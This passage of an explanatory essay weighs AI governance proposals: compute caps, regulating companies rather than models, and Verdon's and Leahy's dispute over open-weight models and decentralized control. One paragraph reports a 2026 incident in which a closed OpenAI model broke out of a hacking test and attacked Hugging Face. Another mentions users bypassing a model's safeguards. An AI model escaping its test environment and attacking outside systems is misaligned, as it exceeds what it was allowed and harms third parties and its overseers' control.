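A developer can improve a finished model with further training, or let it work longer on each answer. Counting only the compute used in the original training run misses both. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for later training. Aguirre's example also caps the computing used to run a system at 10²⁰ FLOP per second, about the peak output of 100,000 H100s. These rules close the obvious gaps, but inspectors would have to know what a data centre is doing as well as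 how many chips it has.

Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thinks regulation should target frontier AI companies rather than individual models, so that the companies' duties cover everything they build. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, he and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that powerful AI systems now combine several models with other software, and that their abilities depend increasingly on those additions and on the compute used to run them. A rule based on training compute may therefore soon be out of date. The revenue tests in California and New York already target companies to some extent.

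In September 2025 Ball told Robert Wiblin that he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90 per cent, but he worried that early regulation would lock society into a bad arrangement before anyone understood the technology's economics. He opposed SB 1047 but supported SB 53 after seeing what newer reasoning models could do. He also accepted that markets, insurance and liability may not deal efficiently with very unlikely catastrophes, which is more than Verdon usually concedes. Regulating companies handles the problem of counting compute better than a cap does, but it does not settle whether a company should be free to build superintelligence at all. It could also miss a small firm that achieves a dangerous result cheaply.

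The draft treaty would take effect once two countries ratified it, which would achieve very little unless they were the United States and China. An American cap alone would cover about three quarters of the world's compute today, but the rest is enough for runs far above 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI therefore proposes a coalition led by both powers, with each able to verify the other's chips and how it uses them. Leahy's plan for mutual checks depends on the same agreement. That agreement would be easier to uphold with a high threshold, because a country that cheated would have to hide tens of thousands of chips instead of a thousand.

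Verdon compared central control to a company of 10,000 people who all report to one chief executive, so everything stops when he goes on holiday. MAGIC would be an extreme case, and a captured licensing body would be worse. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested that MAGIC might instead consist of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories with separate research programmes, which would reduce the risk of a single mistake but leave the monopoly in place.

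Some supporters of a cap also dislike the monopoly. A commenter on *International treaty for global compute caps* argued that if nobody knows how to build AGI safely, an international laboratory is no safer than OpenAI. Miotti could reply that a laboratory without competitors has time to be careful, but time helps only if its researchers can recognize danger before reaching it, and Leahy argues that nobody can do that yet.

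The monitoring also worries people who would trust the laboratory. Inspectors who can see every large computation could use that access for espionage or to favour a domestic company, and a government could use a kill switch meant for dangerous models on one that merely embarrassed it. In 2026 the White House showed that it could remove a model without a compute cap. According to Leahy on Modern CTO, it took Anthropic's Fable offline because users could bypass its safeguards, and was due to let it return on the day he spoke. Technologists protested that every model has this flaw. Leahy thought that strengthened the case for removal, since a flaw that nobody can fix is more dangerous than a fixable one. But by that standard an administration could withdraw any model it chose, so written limits and a right of appeal would matter even to someone who shares his fears.

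### Where the proposals stand

No country has adopted a general compute cap. The EU's threshold remains in force, but it imposes duties and does not prohibit training. In Britain, more than 100 parliamentarians had backed a ControlAI campaign for binding rules on the most powerful systems by December 2025. Leahy said on Modern CTO that more than 90 per cent of the people he met in politics in Washington had never really heard of superintelligence, and that over 80 per cent left a half-hour meeting worried. These are a campaigner's own estimates, and politicians who are worried would not necessarily vote for a ban.

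Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI under human control. Neither statement set a limit on compute or a way to verify one, both of which Leahy's plan would need.

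The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (November 2026) that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact", covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction, the precursor that most worries Leahy, but his aims do not include a compute cap. Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) that Burnham wanted international principles before a dedicated British AI bill, so a statutory limit in Britain is probably some way off.

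## Open models, decentralization and who should control frontier AI

A compute cap would let a small group of officials and licensed laboratories decide how capable AI may become. Verdon would rather spread capable models so widely, mainly through open-weight releases, that nobody can decide for everyone else. Leahy helped build some of the best-known open-weight models, but he has long thought some models would be too dangerous to release.

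### Verdon's case for open models

Verdon said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he wants a "near equilibrium of capabilities", in which the leading companies can stay ahead but open models follow closely enough that no leader can dominate the market. A business that dislikes the leader's prices or politics could then switch to a slightly weaker model on its own machines. Verdon pointed out that Anthropic, xAI, Meta and the French company Mistral had all become competitors to OpenAI, and said that with this much competition people don't have to trust any one company too much.

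Verdon also expects openness to speed up research, which he compared to a search algorithm. Training a model involves many choices, such as how fast to adjust its parameters and how to arrange its layers, and nobody can calculate the best combination in advance. The more people experiment, the more combinations get tried. He objected to President Biden's executive order on these grounds, saying it would make everyone register their graphics processors and "big matrices" with the government and so put off hackers who might later have made key discoveries, some of them in AI safety. The order was much narrower. It required reports on very large training runs and computing clusters, and asked the Commerce Department to study open weights. In July 2024 the department recommended monitoring the risks of open models but not restricting them for the time being.

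The search argument is strong for research that requires access to a model's weights, including much of the work on how models reason internally. It is weaker for frontier training, because a student with a better training method still needs the chips to test it at scale.

Whether a close follower can restrain the leader depends on what the leader can do with its head start. Verdon expects AI progress to follow one long exponential, so a model six months behind would still have most of the leader's abilities. Six months would matter far more if the leader's AI had begun to improve itself. Open weights would then be of little help to anyone without as much computing power as the leader.

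### The OpenAI board and error correction

When Verdon spoke to Fridman, he cited the crisis at OpenAI a few weeks earlier as an example of fragile control. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days. Verdon said a couple of board members had held enough power to bring the company down, and he blamed the ideology of people who want to slow AI. A law firm that later reviewed the affair for OpenAI found a breakdown of trust and concluded that the board had not dismissed Altman over concerns about product safety.

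The crisis therefore supports Verdon's point about fragility more than it supports his explanation of the cause. It is also an odd example for someone who fears concentrated power, because the board was one of the few formal checks on Altman and its attempt to check him failed.

Verdon's remedy is to spread control as quantum error correction spreads information. Whether this works for AI depends on how many holders have to fail before anyone gets hurt. As an illustration, suppose that five organizations each hold a powerful model, and that each has a 10 per cent chance of failing through malice, theft or carelessness, independently of the others. If harm requires a majority of them to fail, its probability is

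10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9 per cent

because there are ten ways for exactly three of the five to fail, five ways for exactly four and one way for all of them. If a single failure is enough, the probability is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. With only one holder, the risk is 10 per cent in both cases.

Real holders would not fail independently, because five companies might build on the same open model and inherit the same hidden flaw. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of a shared flaw that makes all five fail together, and each company's own mistakes bring its total risk back up to 10 per cent.

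| Holders | Harm needs a majority to fail | One failure is enough |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 10% |
| Five, independent | 0.9% | 41% |
| Five, with a possible shared flaw | 5.1% | 28% |

If harm requires a majority of the holders to fail, the shared flaw makes it about six times as likely. If one failure is enough, the shared flaw reduces the risk because more of the failures happen together, but harm is still nearly three times as likely with five holders as with one.

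The other holders might also contain a failure before it does harm. Five independent holders would have to stop about 79 per cent of one another's failures to be as safe as a lone holder whose failure nobody could contain. Open release makes this harder, because it can create thousands of holders whom nobody has vetted. Even 50 holders with a 1 per cent risk each have a 39 per cent chance of at least one failure.

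Verdon told Fridman that quantum error correction adds more errors than it removes if the individual quantum bits are too poor. Majorities have a similar threshold. If each of the five holders had a 60 per cent chance of failing, a majority of them would fail 68 per cent of the time. A quantum computer also needs a decoder, which detects each fault, predicts how it has spread and corrects it. Verdon said that the best decoders work in a hierarchy, with local control at each level. In society, courts, police, regulators and rival companies detect and correct faults, so his analogy supports layers of oversight at least as well as it supports releasing model weights.

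### Fighter jets, hackers and pandemics

The debate used open-source designs for the F-16 to test the case for openness. In MLST's chapter list, this topic takes up about ten minutes, and offence versus defence takes up the next eight. The example is awkward for anyone who thinks openness is always good, because published designs would mainly help states that can build aircraft but lack a modern fighter. Anyone who would keep the designs secret accepts that some technical knowledge is too dangerous to publish, and must explain why frontier AI is different if they want it to be open.

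Unlike AI, a fighter jet has hardly any civilian use. Hotz made a similar point in 2023 when he told Leahy that nuclear bombs only blow up and kill people, while intelligence might let people live forever. But another difference favors Leahy. A country with the F-16's designs is still years away from a working aircraft, whereas anyone with open weights and enough chips can run the model the same day.

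Hotz thought encryption favours the defender and nuclear weapons the attacker, and that AI could favour either. He said his best protection against a manipulative AI would be an AI of his own. Verdon has a similar hope for an "adversarial equilibrium" between AI developers. Leahy told Hotz that this would probably never happen, because nobody knows how to make a superintelligence work for its owner. Unless that problem was solved, he expected many superintelligences to fight or cooperate with one another and ignore humans. If he is right, handing out the models would not give their owners any control.

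For weaker systems, how well decentralization protects people depends largely on the kind of attack. In August 2026 Mowshowitz argued on Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison* that hacking gives gradual warning, because the least secure targets are breached first, while a pathogen either can sustain a pandemic or cannot. He put the chance of a serious biological incident in the next 12 months at roughly 5 per cent. Defenders can often patch software within days, so they have some chance of containing a failure. A vaccine takes months to test and manufacture, and a single release might be enough to start a pandemic. A would-be dictator, however, has to overcome most of the other holders of AI systems. Decentralization therefore suits political takeover, the danger Verdon fears most, but is much worse at preventing an engineered pandemic.

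Both men made some concessions. Verdon conceded points about growth and better institutions in the debate, and had earlier told Fridman that the best balance between centralization and decentralization is "always somewhere in the middle". Leahy admitted that he distrusted the institutions that would have to enforce his limits. He had also told Hotz that the misuse of AI by a small group was a very significant problem, and that a controllable superintelligence in the hands of a sadist could be worse than one that nobody controlled.

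### Leahy's path from EleutherAI

Leahy was cautious about open weights before Conjecture existed. EleutherAI began in 2020, when he joked on a chat server that it would be fun to build something like GPT-3, OpenAI's new language model, and someone took him seriously. The volunteers used chips lent by Google and later by the cloud company CoreWeave. They assembled and released the Pile, about 800 gigabytes of training text.

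He explained the group's reasons in the Open Source Initiative's *Episode 3*, apparently recorded in 2022. Training a large model is very expensive, but experimenting on a finished one is far cheaper, so if EleutherAI paid for the training once, academics and safety researchers could study how such models work and fail. He thought the releases added little danger, because 99 per cent of the damage from GPT-3 had happened when OpenAI published the paper describing it. He argued that if a few hackers could copy the model, the Russian government certainly could.

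Leahy said that EleutherAI had never believed in releasing everything, and that it would have withheld a model of unprecedented size because nobody could know what it might do. He was glad that the optimists had won the old argument over electricity, but he considered nuclear weapons different. By June 2023, when he appeared on Clearer Thinking, he had moved to closed-source work at Conjecture.

So Leahy seems to have changed his mind about how dangerous the next models would be, more than about the principle. But his old argument, that most of the damage happens when a laboratory shows that something is possible, now works against him because it implies that withholding the weights afterwards achieves little. The argument is persuasive about governments that can buy a supercomputer, but not about criminals who could download a dangerous model but never train one. A ban on open frontier models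 would do most to stop such criminals.

### What the evidence shows about open models

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. Mozilla's report on open-source AI found in July that open models had caught up for about 80 per cent of everyday uses, according to Intelligent Machines' *Alex Karp, Alex Karp, Alex Karp* (2026).

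Both findings support Verdon's claim that open models limit the leaders' market power. They are weaker evidence that open models limit the leaders' power in general, because outsiders can compare only public models, and the leading laboratories have stronger unreleased ones. The remaining 20 per cent may also include the hardest work, such as automated AI research, where a lead would matter most. A short lag also has a drawback, since it gives defenders only a few months to prepare before anyone can run a similar model without safeguards.

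Studies of misuse have had mixed results. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss open-weight models in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. Eric Wallace, Olivia Watkins and colleagues reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that the fine-tuned model was still less capable than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, and at most slightly more capable in biology than existing open models. That was reassuring about one release, but if every developer compares its model with those already available, small increases in capability can add up to a large one.

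In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, some of them at EleutherAI, found that filtering text related to biological threats out of the training data was a partial safeguard. The resulting models, with about seven billion parameters, withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning designed to restore the knowledge, but they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. On Cognitive Revolution, Mowshowitz doubted that a subject left out of training would stay out once people fine-tuned the model, or that every developer would agree to weaken its own product.

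In mid-2026 a closed OpenAI model broke out of a test of its hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face, the leading site for sharing open models. Mowshowitz was surprised that the test environment had internet access and that nobody had looked at it for a week. StationLM describes the incident as a pivotal case for people who think defenders need open models. A security team can run an open model on confidential records without sending them to a supplier, and without the risk that a supplier will refuse to help because the work looks like hacking.

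Nvidia has formed the Open Secure AI Alliance with more than 35 companies to make this argument. The companies have a combined market value of $18 trillion, according to StationLM, so support for openness extends beyond the outsiders Verdon wants to protect. Nvidia also gains when more organizations buy chips to run their own models. The incident shows that a closed laboratory can be careless, but a model that attacks a website without being told to would be no safer on thousands of private machines.

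The Republican chairs of two House committees reported on 20 November 2026 that Chinese open models have spread among American start-ups and large companies because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customize (as described in The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, November 2026). The chairs gave Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples, called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

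Ben Horowitz, the other founder of Andreessen Horowitz, had defended open models in July on grounds of security, innovation and competition. In Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini's *Ben Horowitz* (2026), he also discussed what would happen if a few frontier laboratories came to dominate AI. The House chairs' proposal would partly address that concern by building up American open models and excluding Chinese ones from only some kinds of work.

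Chinese models complicate Verdon's idea of decentralization because one government can influence the models that thousands of firms receive, even if each firm holds its own copy. A company that downloads a model can keep using it even if the developer disappears, but it still depends on the developer for the next version. Nathan Labenz, the host of Cognitive Revolution, said after visiting China that the Communist Party already reviews models before release and has delayed some of them.

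### Competition and state force

Verdon relies on rivalry to keep those who hold AI in check, while Leahy thinks rivalry is safe only within limits that the state enforces. Leahy told Hotz that modern people cooperate astonishingly well, and gave the example of a video from what he thought was an eastern European parliament, in which one politician screamed in another's face and nobody threw a punch.

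Mowshowitz read Leahy's remark about state force in the debate as describing how such peace lasts. Verdon pointed out at the time that the remark was a mistake but did not seem alarmed by it. Mowshowitz therefore thought Verdon's later accusation on Twitter that Leahy had called for violence was either deliberate nonsense or a sign of paranoia that Verdon had not shown in the debate.

Verdon's own proposals also depend on state force, since liability would have little effect if a court could not seize the assets of a company that refused to pay. The two men's real disagreement is over timing. Leahy wants the state to act before a catastrophe, while Verdon mostly wants it to wait for evidence of harm.

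Verdon made a serious argument for waiting when he told Fridman that a government can never have enough control to guarantee safety. He said officials who had made AI 99.9999 per cent safe could always demand more surveillance to add another nine. Legislators could answer by fixing an acceptable level of risk in advance, as regulators do for aircraft parts, but those regulators have decades of accident records and nobody has comparable data for superintelligence.

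### One controller or many

Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, fears concentrated power as Verdon does but is much more willing to slow down. He calls his position d/acc, for defensive or decentralized acceleration. He thinks people should speed up technologies that protect them, such as vaccines and secure software, ahead of those that help attackers. He has argued that geography once shaped politics by favouring defence or attack: island powers that traded by sea tended to value freedom and openness, while people on the Mongolian steppe had to conquer or be conquered. Alongside its interview with him, 80,000 Hours promoted an investor's programme for founders who want to build defensive businesses. The programme pays their living expenses for 12 weeks in return for an option to invest $250,000.

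Verdon described d/acc to Fridman as an attempt at a middle ground between e/acc and AI safety. He and Buterin discussed their differences in *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, a March 2026 show from a16z crypto, Andreessen Horowitz's cryptocurrency arm. They spent 18 minutes on open source, open hardware and AI that runs on people's own devices, then discussed whether anyone should slow AI down. According to Coinlive, Buterin said he was not against AGI but thought it would be safer in eight years than in four. He argued that adding computing power does not by itself speed up developments that take account of people and their individual circumstances.

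Verdon and Buterin disagree here. Verdon mainly fears that a few people will control AI, and open models address that fear directly. Buterin also fears that nobody will control it, and faster progress makes that more likely even if everyone has a copy. In January 2025 he suggested that governments might need a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency. The proposal is remarkable from someone so wary of central authority, and Verdon would have good reason to ask who would control that power.

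Mowshowitz thinks every choice here is bad. On Cognitive Revolution he said that if one group controlled the most advanced AI, it would not have to outpace ruthless competitors and could keep some areas of life free of AI decisions, but it would be deciding for everyone. If control were spread widely, nobody would be deciding, and competition would push people to hand more and more of civilization to AI systems until humans could no longer compete.

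"None of these decisions are good," Mowshowitz said. "All of them sound terrifying." He thought people usually guard against the danger they understand best. Those with a strong sense of what concentrated power does reject it and hope that superintelligence isn't real, without noticing that they have ruled out every solution to the danger it poses. That description fits Verdon better than Buterin. Mowshowitz prefers to slow down and look for a better option, with limits on training runs and on the computing power available to unreleased models. Governments would probably have to enforce those limits, which would give them some of the power that Verdon wants to keep from them.
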